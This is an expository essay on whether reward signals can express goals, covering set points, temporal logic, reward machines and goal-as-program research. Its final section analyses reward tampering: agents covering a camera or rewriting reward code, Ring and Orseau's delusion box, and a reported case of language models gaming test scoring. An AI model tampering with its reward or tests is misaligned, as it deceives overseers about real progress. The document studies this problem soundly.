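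The problem arises because the task requires a relation between actions in different places. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent may cross a grid in any direction but must always move in the same one. A designer who would be satisfied with one acceptable policy can still reward that policy. Alice could ask for music in Area 1 and a story in Area 2, though that is more specific than what she wanted.

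To estimate how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers do not choose tasks at random, so these experiments do not measure how often the limit matters in practice.

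Abel and colleagues found an efficient procedure that takes a finite environment and a task, and either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the procedure looks for a reward that ranks them above every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them by a single action. But a task may be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward expresses it in both, so the designer has to know which environment the agent will work in.

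### Several objectives, risk and what might have happened

Skalse and Abate study three broader families of task. In the first, a task has several objectives, each with its own reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on these objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of their rewards.

Suppose one policy gives Area 1 ten hours of care and Area 2 none, another does the reverse, and a third gives each area five. A nursemaid that cares most about the worse-off area will prefer the even split. But in any weighted sum, the even split scores exactly halfway between the other two, so it can never beat both. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from degenerate cases, a weighted sum also cannot express a strict order of priorities, or a minimum standard that one objective must meet before the agent pursues another.

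One response is to keep the rewards separate, as a list of numbers, and train the agent with methods built for several objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) argue against Silver and colleagues' reliance on a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough*, the journal version, discusses a vector of rewards as the alternative. This would help the nursemaid, but the change is limited because a vector still consists of rewards, and someone has to decide how the agent should trade them off.

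The next family of objectives involves risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists represent this caution by making each extra unit worth less than the last, for example by taking the square root of the total. The safe policy then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

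A Markov reward generally cannot reproduce an objective such as the square root of total points, because the value of the next point depends on how many the agent already has. The first point adds 1, and the second adds only about 0.41. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every possible course of events the same way, the total of one must be a fixed multiple of the other's total plus a constant. Their proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical cases.

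Silver and colleagues list risk-averse utilities among the things that a scalar reward can represent, while Skalse and Abate conclude that it can't represent them. The two claims are compatible because Silver and colleagues let the environment compute the reward from everything that has happened so far, whereas Skalse and Abate let it depend only on the current state and action.

The last family of tasks depends on what could happen, whether or not it does. One example is the instruction never to put a baby where no nursemaid could reach it. A nursemaid may break this rule on a day when no baby needs help, so nothing that happens that day reveals the mistake. A designer who knows the nursery can penalize every unreachable spot, but if someone moves a fence, the list of spots is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, but that no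 single reward can express it in all of them unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

They think listing the spots goes against the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents work in places the designer doesn't know. That seems right for a robot trained in a simulation and then sent somewhere else, but the objection matters less for a machine that stays in one well-mapped nursery.

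### How much does extra memory repair?

Reward can handle many of these examples if the agent's state includes more information. If the nanny's state includes its previous activity, Alice can give it a point whenever the next activity is different. Both acceptable policies then earn a point per visit, and both unacceptable ones earn nothing. If the state includes the running total, a designer can make the agent cautious about risk by rewarding it with the increase in the total's square root. Some designers use a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached.

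Bowling and colleagues endorse this kind of repair. The two-state task violates only their last condition. So does a risk example in which an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the agent dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so it must remember the first number. In their framework, the designer may also compute the reward from things the agent cannot observe.

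These repairs answer the simplest version of the case against reward. The theorems of Abel and colleagues apply only to rewards that depend on the latest step alone, so they do not show that numerical rewards in general cannot express goals.

Extra memory does not remove every limitation. The limit on expected injuries concerns an average over possible futures, which a record of one actual history cannot contain. A reward signal also still cannot express strict priorities or incomparable options. Finally, the designer has to know what the agent should remember. The nanny's previous activity matters for Alice's task but is irrelevant to keeping babies out of ditches, so the goal partly determines what the state includes before the designer specifies a reward.

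### Expressing a goal is not the same as teaching it

A reward can rank every policy correctly and still give the agent little help in learning a good one. Abel and colleagues note that reward both defines the task and provides "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Their theorems concern only reward's role in defining the task.

The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* illustrates the problem with a songbird whose brain already has a mechanism for judging songs. The obvious reward, song quality, would also influence how the bird divides its time between singing and other activities, such as foraging. Suppose foraging always earns 5, a beginner's song earns 2 and an expert's earns 9. The beginner learns to forage instead of practising, and the expert keeps singing when it no longer needs practice and ought to eat.

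Separate signals would avoid this, with one training the muscles that produce the song and another training the choice of how to spend the day. A single reward based on the bird's number of offspring might favour the right amount of singing and eating, but it would arrive months too late for the bird to learn which note was flat. The example gives a designer a practical reason to put more than one evaluation inside an agent, though it doesn't refute the reward hypothesis.

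### When the goal is an input

Whether an agent has goals after successful training on a suitable reward depends on what "goal" means. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the word in two ways, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) observes. It can mean maximising total reward or achieving something particular, such as grasping a spoon.

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning builds the second sense into the agent. An ordinary policy chooses an action from the current state. A goal-conditioned policy chooses it from the state and a goal:

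π(a | s, g)

Here a is the action, s the state and g the goal. The reward also depends on g. For example, a nanny might receive a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the place that g specifies. If the infirmary is three steps away and Area 1 is six, its highest possible total reward is −3 when g is the infirmary and −6 when g is Area 1. Standing still is equally bad for both goals, but a step towards the infirmary may be good for the first goal and bad for the second.

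The designer trains the agent on many goals. Afterwards, changing the goal g from the infirmary to Area 1 changes the nanny's route with no further learning. An ordinary policy trained to reach the infirmary would need new rewards and more training to reach Area 1.

The design also makes use of failures. If a nanny sets out for the infirmary and ends up in Area 2, the designer can relabel the attempt as a successful trip to Area 2 by changing only the goal and recomputing the reward.

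A goal-conditioned agent therefore has a goal in the narrow sense, because an internal state represents where the nanny is to go, and changing that state changes what the agent does. A defender of reward can correctly reply that g is just one more part of the state and that the agent still maximises a single number. So an agent can satisfy Sutton's hypothesis and also have internal goals.

Not every agent needs a goal input such as g. AlphaZero, for example, always plays to win. But the nursemaid may receive the same view of Area 1 while looking for a missing baby and while making space for new arrivals, and the right command may differ. Its internal state must then differ too. The difference could be a goal, or it could be a trace of recent events linked by habit to the right action. One test is whether it can be changed directly, as g can, and whether the nursemaid then pursues the new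 end by means it has never used for that end before.

### Does the goal come before the reward?

Goal-conditioned learning computes the reward from the goal, and there is evidence that people work in a similar way. Molinaro and Collins compare two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing. Seeing a familiar jacket rewards the first skier but distracts the second. They cite evidence that marathon runners' satisfaction depends on the times they had set themselves. They also cite evidence that people can instantly value a neutral outcome and learn from it if it fits their current goal, even when the outcome is too unfamiliar to have gained value from past association with food or money.

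*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) suggests how goals and reward might work together. It proposes that people learn efficiently when they compress complicated information about a goal into a stable reward function. Judging whether an outcome serves the goal takes effort at first, but as this becomes more automatic, it leaves more resources for learning. People who processed the reward faster also learned better. This correlation fits the account but can't establish it alone, since some people may be quicker at everything.

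The proposal is an attractive middle position in which the agent learns from reward, as defenders of reward say, but constructs the reward function from a goal it already has.

Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue against turning all goals into reward functions. They accept that defining goals this way is economical but find it inadequate both for a person telling a machine what to do and for an agent setting its own tasks.

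It is hard for a person to translate what they want into a reward function. A parent can ask a robot to tidy the toys without waking the baby, but a reward function needs a number for every outcome, including a half-tidied room with a stirring baby, and the parent may have no such numbers in mind. Reward functions can also be hard to use for an agent that invents its own tasks. If the function is only a long table of numbers, the agent cannot easily see what the task is about, or create a new task by keeping the toys and replacing the baby with a sleeping dog.

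A defender of reward functions can answer that a reward function can be a short piece of code that mentions toys and babies, rather than a table. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) represents goals in that form. This brings the two sides close together, since both accept that a goal can yield a reward and that the reward came from something with more structure than a number. In slides for a talk on their proposal, Davidson and Gureckis leave open how goals that extend over time fit the Markov assumption, and whether goals belong to the agent or to its environment.

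### Goals that determine the states

Even goal-conditioned learning usually assumes that the states of the world are already defined. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that the goal also determines these states. It defines a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, much as Bowling and colleagues do. Two distributions that are equally good for the goal belong to the same state, called a telic state, from the Greek for "end".

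Suppose a person can walk to the park by any of six routes. If they only want to get there, all six are equivalent, so they form one telic state. If they also want coffee, the routes that pass the café form one state and the rest form another. The streets are the same in both cases, but the goal determines which differences between routes matter and which routes are better. Standard reinforcement learning instead describes the states first and then attaches rewards to them.

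In this framework, learning means bringing the experiences that a policy produces closer to the ones in a desired telic state. Amir and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the walker wants to pass the café on 80 per cent of walks and currently passes it with probability p:

D = 0.8 ln(0.8/p) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1 − p))

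The gap is about 0.83 when p is 20 per cent, about 0.19 when p is 50 per cent, and zero when p is 80 per cent.

Amir and colleagues present this as an extension of reinforcement learning, in which maximising total reward is one goal among many. That is fair, because a Markov reward can express any goal, as they define it, that meets Bowling and colleagues' five conditions. Amir and colleagues add an account of what the agent should notice and remember, which the defender of richer states had left to the designer.

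Some of the paper's details are less convincing. In one example, an animal must visit several places in order, within set times, to get food. The paper says that a standard method would generally need exponentially many states to record whether the animal has visited each place. Ten places in any order would indeed give 1,024 combinations, but if the order is fixed, a counter with eleven values and a clock would usually be enough. The paper also predicts that agents using telic states would learn such tasks faster than agents that learn their states from reward, but this has not yet been tested.

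The mathematics also has a gap. Amir and colleagues treat two distributions as equivalent when their chances of success differ by no more than a small amount, because real agents cannot detect tiny differences in probability. If that amount is 5 percentage points, 60 per cent is equivalent to 64, and 64 to 68, but 60 is not equivalent to 68. This equivalence does not sort distributions into separate states without a further rule, such as fixed bands.

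Amir and colleagues also apply the idea to choosing goals. If an agent's values depend on its goal, using those values to choose the goal seems circular. They suggest choosing partly by whether small enough policy changes would let the agent reach all the telic states that a goal creates. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) also describes refining a goal that is too remote until every telic state is within reach.

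Suppose no single change to the walker's policy may exceed 0.25 on the scale above. Going straight from 20 to 80 per cent would exceed that limit. Going from 20 to 50 measures about 0.22 and from 50 to 80 about 0.19, so an intermediate goal of 50 per cent makes the final goal reachable. Amir and colleagues compare this with chess, where a player in the opening does better to aim at developing pieces than at checkmate.

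This is a sensible way to turn a distant goal into a usable one, but it cannot determine which distant goal an agent should have. A nursemaid that wanted only to keep watching a blank wall could also reach every state its goal created.

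## Goals built from parts: compositional content

The simplest internal goal is a number. A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares that setting with the room temperature and adjusts the heating until the two match. Some psychologists think human goals work in much this way, with many settings instead of one. But a goal such as "recharge the baby before moving it, unless it is injured" seems to need parts that an agent can rearrange, as a speaker rearranges words. Such a goal has compositional content, because its meaning depends on reusable parts and how they fit together.

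### Goals as set points

William Powers and his colleagues first published perceptual control theory in 1960. In this theory, a goal is a reference value for something the agent perceives, and behaviour is whatever brings the perception to that value. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, derive how closely the two will match. For a heater with variable output, and with some scaling constants set to 1, their equation becomes:

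p = (G × r + D) / (1 + G)

Here p is the perceived temperature, r is the setting, and D is the temperature the room would have without heating. G, the loop gain, measures how strongly the system responds to an error. Suppose r is 20 degrees and G is 99. If D is 5 degrees, the room reaches 19.85 degrees. If D falls to −5, the system still brings the room to 19.75 by running the heater harder, without needing to forecast the weather or plan for cold days.

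A set point differs from a reward signal. Suppose a heating system's reward is the negative of the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. The reward is −2 at both 18 and 22 degrees, so it doesn't show whether the heating should go up or down. Comparing the temperature with the set point gives both the size and the direction of the error.

Set points explain why animals often vary their behaviour to keep a result the same. In an experiment cited by Powers and colleagues, rats had to press a lever for all their food. When the number of presses needed for each gram rose from 20 to 1,000, the rats pressed far more and went on eating 20 to 25 grams a day. Powers and colleagues call this inexplicable if reward simply strengthens the behaviour that produces it, since each press now produced less food. But a reward theory can also explain it if food is more rewarding to a hungry rat.

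The theory can also describe some behaviour in detail. In a one-minute demonstration, a person used a mouse to follow a moving target, with an error of about 10 per cent of the target's range. A model with a single control loop and a short delay matched the person's movements to within 3.6 per cent, so it reproduced some of the person's mistakes. But the program had fitted the model's settings to that same minute, which is easier than predicting a new one.

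Powers and colleagues arrange control loops in a hierarchy of eleven levels, where a higher loop acts by changing the settings of the loops below it. In the nursery, a loop for a baby's charge might set where a nanny should be, and a loop for the nanny's position might set the speed of its wheels. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier's *On the self-regulation of behavior* (1998) also combines feedback with a hierarchy of goals, and considers how expecting success affects whether people persist. Mary Powers (1994) objected that psychologists who borrowed the theory, beginning with Carver and Scheier, had distorted some of its main concepts.

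Conflict arises in this hierarchy when two loops set different targets for the same variable. Suppose one loop sets a nanny's target position at 0 metres, beside the ditch, and another sets it at 10 metres, at the infirmary. The nanny may settle at 5 metres, where it can't help either baby.

### Sloman's argument for structure

In a 1993 position paper, Sloman agreed that the mind is a control system but argued that numerical variables are not enough to describe it. A thermostat's temperature reading works a little like a belief and its setting a little like a desire, but each varies along only one dimension. Many human control states can also gain, lose and rearrange parts, much as a sentence can gain a clause.

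Suppose the nursemaid has the goal of taking baby A to the recharge point. It then learns that the recharge point may be busy, and changes the goal to "take A to the recharge point, or to Area 4 if the recharge point is busy". This change adds a second place and a condition that determines which place applies, without raising or lowering any quantity in the old goal.

Structure allows several kinds of goal that a single target value does not provide by itself:

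| What structure adds | A goal for the nursemaid | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Keep A and B out of the same area | Many arrangements will do, so there is no single one to aim for |
| Conditions | If the infirmary is full, take A to Area 4 | The goal requires nothing while the infirmary has space |
| Order in time | Recharge A, then take it to Area 1 | The same two events in the opposite order fail |
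| Quantification | Check every baby by noon | The goal covers a baby that arrives at eleven |
| Reuse | Recharge B, then take it to Area 1 | The nursemaid can understand a new goal from familiar parts |

Reusing parts also saves storage. Nine babies and five places give 45 goals of the form "baby at place" and another 1,800 of the form "one baby at a place before a different baby at a place". A system with a separate loop for each goal would need 1,845 loops, while a system that builds goals from parts would reuse only 16: nine names, five places, "at" and "before".

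A designer could number every possible goal, so that 1,207 meant recharging A and 1,208 meant keeping B out of the ditch. The nursemaid would then store only a number, but it could not use that number as a set point. The gap between 1,207 and 1,208 does not measure how different the goals are, and moving from one number to the other does not achieve either goal. The nursemaid would have to decode the number into the parts of the goal before acting.

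A set point can still track progress on a structured goal. For "check every baby by noon", the nursemaid could count the unchecked babies and try to bring the count to 0. The number is useful because another process determines what qualifies as a baby and as checking it.

A control theorist can rightly reply that Powers's theory covers more than quantities such as temperature, because its hierarchy includes levels for relationships, sequences and programs. However, each signal in the hierarchy is the magnitude of one perception. At the program level, the signal might measure how far a certain program is under way, while the program's steps depend on the connections that compute the signal.

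Powers and colleagues propose that new control systems arise through reorganisation, which changes these connections at random until some basic need is satisfied. This might explain how a child slowly learns a skill, but it doesn't explain well how someone can hear "put the smallest baby beside the one you moved last" and immediately adopt that goal, having never held it before. Sloman's argument is strongest here, because it concerns how quickly an agent can form new goals as well as which goals it can have.

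### A nursery goal in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for stating what must be true at different times. Suppose the nursemaid must ensure that whenever a baby's charge is low, the baby stays out of the ditch until it has recharged. In symbols:

∀b G( low(b) → ( ¬ditch(b) U charged(b) ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀b | For every baby b |
| G | At this step and every later step |
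| low(b) | The charge of b is below 20 per cent |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| ¬ | Not |
| ditch(b) | b is in the ditch |
| U | The left side stays true until the right side becomes true |
| charged(b) | The charge of b is at least 80 per cent |

The brackets show which parts belong together. Yao, Alechina and Logan define these time operators over a finite sequence of steps in *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*. "x U y" is true at step i if y is true at some step j, at or after step i, and x is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

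Under this definition, "until" requires the recharge to happen, which the English wording leaves open. If a baby's charge is low when the day ends and it never recharges, the goal isn't met, even if the baby stayed out of the ditch. A designer who only wanted to keep babies with low charge out of the ditch would need a different operator, usually called "weak until".

Yao and colleagues use such formulas as goals for belief-desire-intention agents, which are planning programs with explicit commitments. Their examples include a rover that must reach a location without falling into a hole, and one that must recharge at some point and never let its battery run out. If a goal requires two results in no particular order, the agent can choose the order that suits its other goals.

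Yao and colleagues' language cannot express the nursery goal as it stands, because it has no symbol for "every baby" and doesn't allow "until" inside G. They treat anything after G as a restriction on the agent's other plans and give it no plan of its own. The nursery goal needs one, because the nursemaid has to get a baby recharged whenever its charge is low.

### From a formula to a reward

A reward machine can turn a structured goal into a reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of states with a starting state, rules for moving between states, rules for issuing rewards and, if the task can finish, some final states. The machine responds to events that the agent reports, such as "charge low".

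For one baby, the nursery goal needs two working states. In "Safe", the baby has no recharge pending. In "At risk", its charge has been low and it has not yet recharged. The machine starts in Safe and stays in its current state after any event that is not in the table.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Charge low, baby out of the ditch | At risk | 0 |
| Safe | Charge low, baby in the ditch | Failed | 0 |
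| Safe | The day ends | Finished | 1 |
| At risk | Charge reaches 80 per cent | Safe | 0 |
| At risk | Baby enters the ditch before then | Failed | 0 |
| At risk | The day ends | Failed | 0 |

One day might go like this:

| Step | Charge | Where the baby is | State after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | In the ditch | Safe | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | Area 2 | Safe | 0 |
| 3 | 18% | Area 2 | At risk | 0 |
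| 4 | 12% | In a nanny's arms | At risk | 0 |
| 5 | 45% | At the recharge point | At risk | 0 |
| 6 | 85% | At the recharge point | Safe | 0 |
| Day ends | | | Finished | 1 |

Suppose the nanny had taken the baby off the recharge point at step 5 and let it fall into the ditch. The machine would have moved to Failed, even though the baby was allowed to be in the ditch at step 1, with 45 per cent charge. The two cases differ because the machine's state records what happened earlier. Extra memory of this kind lets an ordinary reward express more goals.

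The machine gives a reward of 1 exactly when the formula is true of that baby's day. It would be a mistake to add a point for every recharge to help the nursemaid learn from such a late reward. The nursemaid could then get more reward by letting batteries run low more often, even though the formula is also true on a day when no battery runs low.

Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with an established method that gives each state a potential, Φ, and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. If Safe has a potential of 1, At risk has 0, and γ is 1, the nursemaid loses a point when a battery runs low and gets it back when the baby recharges, so it gains nothing from repeating the cycle.

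An agent that can inspect its reward machine may also learn faster. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, a robot must collect coffee and then take it to an office. It earns nothing if it reaches the office without coffee. But it can tell from the machine that the same move would have earned a point if it had already collected the coffee, so it can learn the way to the office from a failed attempt.

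Dividing a task into stages can also lead an agent to a worse solution. When the robot learned each stage as a separate skill, it went to the nearest coffee station, even though a different one would have made the whole trip shorter. The goal's structure was useful, but the best way to complete the first stage depended on the second.

Reward machines have a fixed number of states, so they cannot count without limit. For example, no reward machine can check that Area 1 and Area 2 received the same number of visits, however long the day is. Reward machines are also awkward for goals that cover every member of a group. The formula for nine babies is no longer than the formula for one, but a single machine for all nine would need 512 working states, one for each combination of Safe and At risk. The designer could instead run nine small machines side by side, but would have to add another when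 a new baby arrived.

One violation also makes the formula false for the rest of the day. A nursemaid rewarded only by this machine would then have no reason to rescue the baby from the ditch, because it could no longer earn the point. Yao and colleagues note that a designer can treat a restriction as a preference by making the penalty finite and letting the machine leave the failure state. The designer then has to decide how bad each violation is, which the original formula does not specify.

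### Games as programs

People invent goals with this kind of structure, often just for fun. Davidson and colleagues studied how they do it by asking people to make up single-player games, each with a scoring system, in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. The researchers contacted 192 people online, and 114 finished the experiment. They kept 98 games after excluding those that were unclear, duplicated or against the rules.

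They translated each game by hand into a small programming language based on PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Every program has a section on how to play and another on how to score. It may also include instructions for setting up the room and a condition for ending the game. A game of throwing a ball into a bin might require the following sequence:

1. The player holds a ball.
2. The ball is moving and the player is not holding it.
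3. The ball is in the bin and has stopped moving.

The program counts how often this sequence occurs and awards points. Replacing "bin" with "top shelf" produces a new game without changing the rest of the program. Other games are more elaborate, such as throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

When Davidson and colleagues ignored which objects a game used, they found 126 structures in the 98 games. The five most common accounted for 47.5 per cent of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. People also drew on common sense about objects. They mostly threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

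This is good evidence that people reuse familiar parts and add unusual ones, but weaker evidence that the mind stores goals as programs. Davidson and colleagues designed the language around these games and revised it as they translated them, so some of the reuse may come from the language. Participants were also asked for games with scores, which are easier to write as programs than many other goals. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

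They then built a model to invent new games. It combines 89 features of each game, such as the size of the program and whether its parts relate to one another, into a fitness score. The model learned how much weight to give each feature by comparing the human games with a much larger set of versions the researchers had damaged by randomly replacing parts of the programs.

The model uses an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites to search for new games. It keeps an archive divided into niches for different types of game. It picks a game from the archive and changes it at random or combines it with part of another. It adds the new game to the archive if its niche is empty or if it has a higher fitness score than the game already there. Because games compete only within their niche, one successful type can't replace all the others.

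Of the 2,000 programs the model produced, 1,889 had a higher fitness score than the lowest-scoring human game, and half scored above the median human game. The model was searching for high scores, so this does not show that the games were good. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked 100 other people to rate human games and two kinds of generated game on five-point scales, and collected 892 sets of ratings. The generated games were either "matched", from niches that also contained a human game, or "unmatched", from niches that did not.

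| Rating | Human games minus matched games | Human games minus unmatched games |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Helpful for learning to use the room | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Difficult | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |

None of the differences between human and matched games was statistically significant. Human games scored significantly higher than unmatched games for being understandable, fun to play, fun to watch and human-like.

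So the model could produce convincing variations on the kinds of game people had invented, but did less well with new kinds. Some of its games combined parts that made sense separately but not together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that matched games are as good as human ones. The estimate for human-likeness is uncertain enough to allow a true gap of about 0.7 points, and the raters did not agree closely.

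Games with higher fitness scores seemed more human-like and more fun to play, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model gave its highest scores to the most typical games. When they stopped it from combining parts of different programs, its performance fell substantially. This suggests that recombination helps the model, though it does not show that people invent goals the same way.

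In this work, an interpreter connects structured goals to reward by turning each program into a state machine, much like a reward machine, that takes a record of play and computes a score. A reinforcement learner could train on that score, but the score alone would not identify the game, since three balls in the bin and three blocks on the desk might both earn 3 points.

### Can a list of numbers do the same work?

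A defender of learned representations can accept that goals need structure and still reject explicit symbols. Neural networks represent information as vectors (lists of numbers), which can preserve structure if their parts have different roles. Suppose (1, 0) represents baby A and (0, 1) represents baby B. Adding these vectors gives (1, 1) whichever baby should go first, so the sum loses the order. If a four-number vector uses its first two places for the first baby and its last two for the second, "A before B" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "B before A" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0).

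This shows that compositional content does not require written symbols. Using many numbers is not enough, however, because the agent has to use them in a way that keeps the roles separate. A network might learn a less tidy arrangement that does the same job, perhaps with each role spread over thousands of numbers. This could have advantages, since similar goals could have similar vectors and a small error need not make a goal meaningless.

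Experiments on animals show that brains reuse parts across tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2026), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, recorded neural activity in monkeys that switched between tasks. The monkeys' brains used shared patterns of activity for what they saw and for how they responded, and connected the ones each task required. Tafazoli and colleagues point out that artificial networks trained on several tasks also reuse components.

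The Transmitter's *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems* describes another experiment, in which monkeys learned to draw simple symbols. When they later drew complex shapes made of those symbols, the activity patterns for the symbols recurred together in the ventral premotor cortex, an area involved in movement. Tian, Hanuska and colleagues (2026) call the ability to recombine pieces of knowledge according to rules "compositional generalization". These findings support the idea that the brain reuses parts, but they do not show that monkeys can have goals containing "if", "not" or "every".

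Researchers also use "compositional" for something simpler. Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of compositional control*, had people chase fleeing prey on a screen with a joystick. They tested 50 healthy people and 19 patients who had electrodes in their brains to monitor epilepsy. In their model, each of two prey has its own controller, which tries to reduce the player's errors in position and velocity. The player's movement is a blend:

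u = w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂

Here u₁ is the best movement for pursuing the more valuable prey, u₂ is the best movement for pursuing the other, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. People spent 36 to 43 per cent of their time in a blended state, with w between 0.15 and 0.85. The blended model explained their behaviour better than a model in which they pursued only one prey at a time. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted major changes in the blend.

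The estimates of w are noisy. When Chericoni and colleagues tested their method on simulated players with known weights, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.57 with the true values. Still, the results suggest that set-point control describes part of human pursuit well, and that people can combine two goals without putting them into anything like a sentence.

Blending goals cannot do everything that structuring them can. Heading between two prey can make sense while both are moving, because the player may get a chance at either, but a nanny that went halfway between the ditch and the infirmary would help nobody. A weight of 0.5 also doesn't distinguish "catch both", "catch either" and "catch the first, then the second". The weight could move from 1 to 0 during a chase and produce the right order even if the player had not represented that order in advance.

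Testing an agent on new combinations can show whether its learned vectors have the structure that blending lacks. With nine babies, there are 72 goals of the form "recharge one baby before another". A researcher could train a network on 36 of them, with every baby appearing in both positions, and then test it on the other 36. A further test could add the condition "unless the first baby is injured", which the network had seen in training only with other kinds of goal. If the network succeeded, its goals would be compositional in every way that matters to its behaviour, even if nobody could find a separate symbol for "before" inside it. If it succeeded only on the goals it had practised, it would have learned those goals individually without learning how to build new ones from their parts.

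## What a goal refers to: the world or a signal

A goal such as "recharge baby A before baby B" has reusable parts, but its structure does not determine which babies A and B are. A goal has referential content if it is about particular things or states, so that whether the agent has achieved it depends on them. Some goals are about things outside the agent, and others are about a signal it receives, such as a sensor reading or a reward. The difference matters most when the agent can change the signal.

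### Beliefs, goals and numbers

Suppose the nursemaid believes that baby A is in Area 1 and has the goal that A be in Area 1. If A is really in Area 2, the nursemaid should correct its belief, but pursue its goal by moving the baby to Area 1. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas an agent with a goal tries to make the world match the goal.

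The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective can fix the mistake by changing what he wrote. But if the man was supposed to buy butter, changing his shopping list would not fix his mistake.

A goal's satisfaction condition is what has to be true for the goal to succeed. For the nursemaid's goal, baby A has to be in Area 1. If A wanders into Area 1 without the nursemaid knowing, the goal has still succeeded.

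A number has no satisfaction condition until something interprets it. The 20 on a thermostat refers to room temperature because the thermostat compares it with a thermometer in the room. If an engineer connected the same device to a humidity sensor and a humidifier, the 20 would refer to humidity. Similarly, a reward of 9 indicates nine healthy babies only while the program that computes it counts healthy babies.

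### Three nursemaids

Suppose a camera watches the ditch. One program turns its picture into a reading of "safe" or "danger", and another turns the reading into a reward of 1 or 0. Three nursemaids could use this equipment:

- The reward nursemaid chooses the plan that it expects to bring the most reward.
- The sensor nursemaid wants the reading to be "safe".
- The model nursemaid wants the babies to be safe, and judges plans by using its model of the nursery to predict what will happen to them.

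On most days, all three send a nanny when a baby falls in. But suppose they could also tape a picture of an empty ditch over the camera, or rewrite the program that computes the reward. If a rescue works nine times in ten and tampering always works, each nursemaid has these chances of getting what it wants:

| Plan | Reward nursemaid | Sensor nursemaid | Model nursemaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a nanny | 90% | 90% | 90% |
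| Cover the camera | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Rewrite the reward program | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only the model nursemaid has no reason to tamper, because it predicts that tampering would leave the baby in the ditch. The sensor nursemaid has a goal in the narrow sense, an internal state that represents something to achieve, but this goal does not protect the babies because it refers to the sensor's signal rather than to them.

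*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studied this problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. At first the box passes on every observation unchanged, but the agent can program it to produce any observations it chooses.

A reward maximiser will program the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If P is the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r is the average reward it expects from leaving the box alone, it will start using the box no later than when:

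P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.6, the agent needs to be about 71 per cent sure that the box exists. This is a cautious estimate because it assumes that trying to use a nonexistent box earns no reward, while honest work in a world without a box could earn the full reward.

An agent with a goal defined by its observations also uses the box. In Ring and Orseau's version, each extra step before success halves the value of succeeding. If the box can produce the right observations in one step and real success takes five, using the box has a higher expected value when the agent thinks the chance that the box exists is above 1 in 16. To use the box, this agent has to replace its observations of the world with false ones, whereas the reward maximiser can change just its reward and still see everything else.

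The reward maximiser therefore still has a use for accurate information. If something could alter its program and so end its stream of reward, it may behave much like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. They offer arguments rather than complete proofs, and their agents are idealised and need not be computable.

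Real systems can also find shortcuts of this kind. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that some recent language models had raised their scores on programming tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring code or interfering with the test. Researchers use the term reward hacking for any way of getting a high score that the designer did not intend. This behaviour does not show which nursemaid the models resemble, because a model might have the score as its goal or might have learned habits that earned reward during training.

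### Computing value from a model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from that model. Hibbard compared this with his concern for his dogs. He could not see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Watching a film would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

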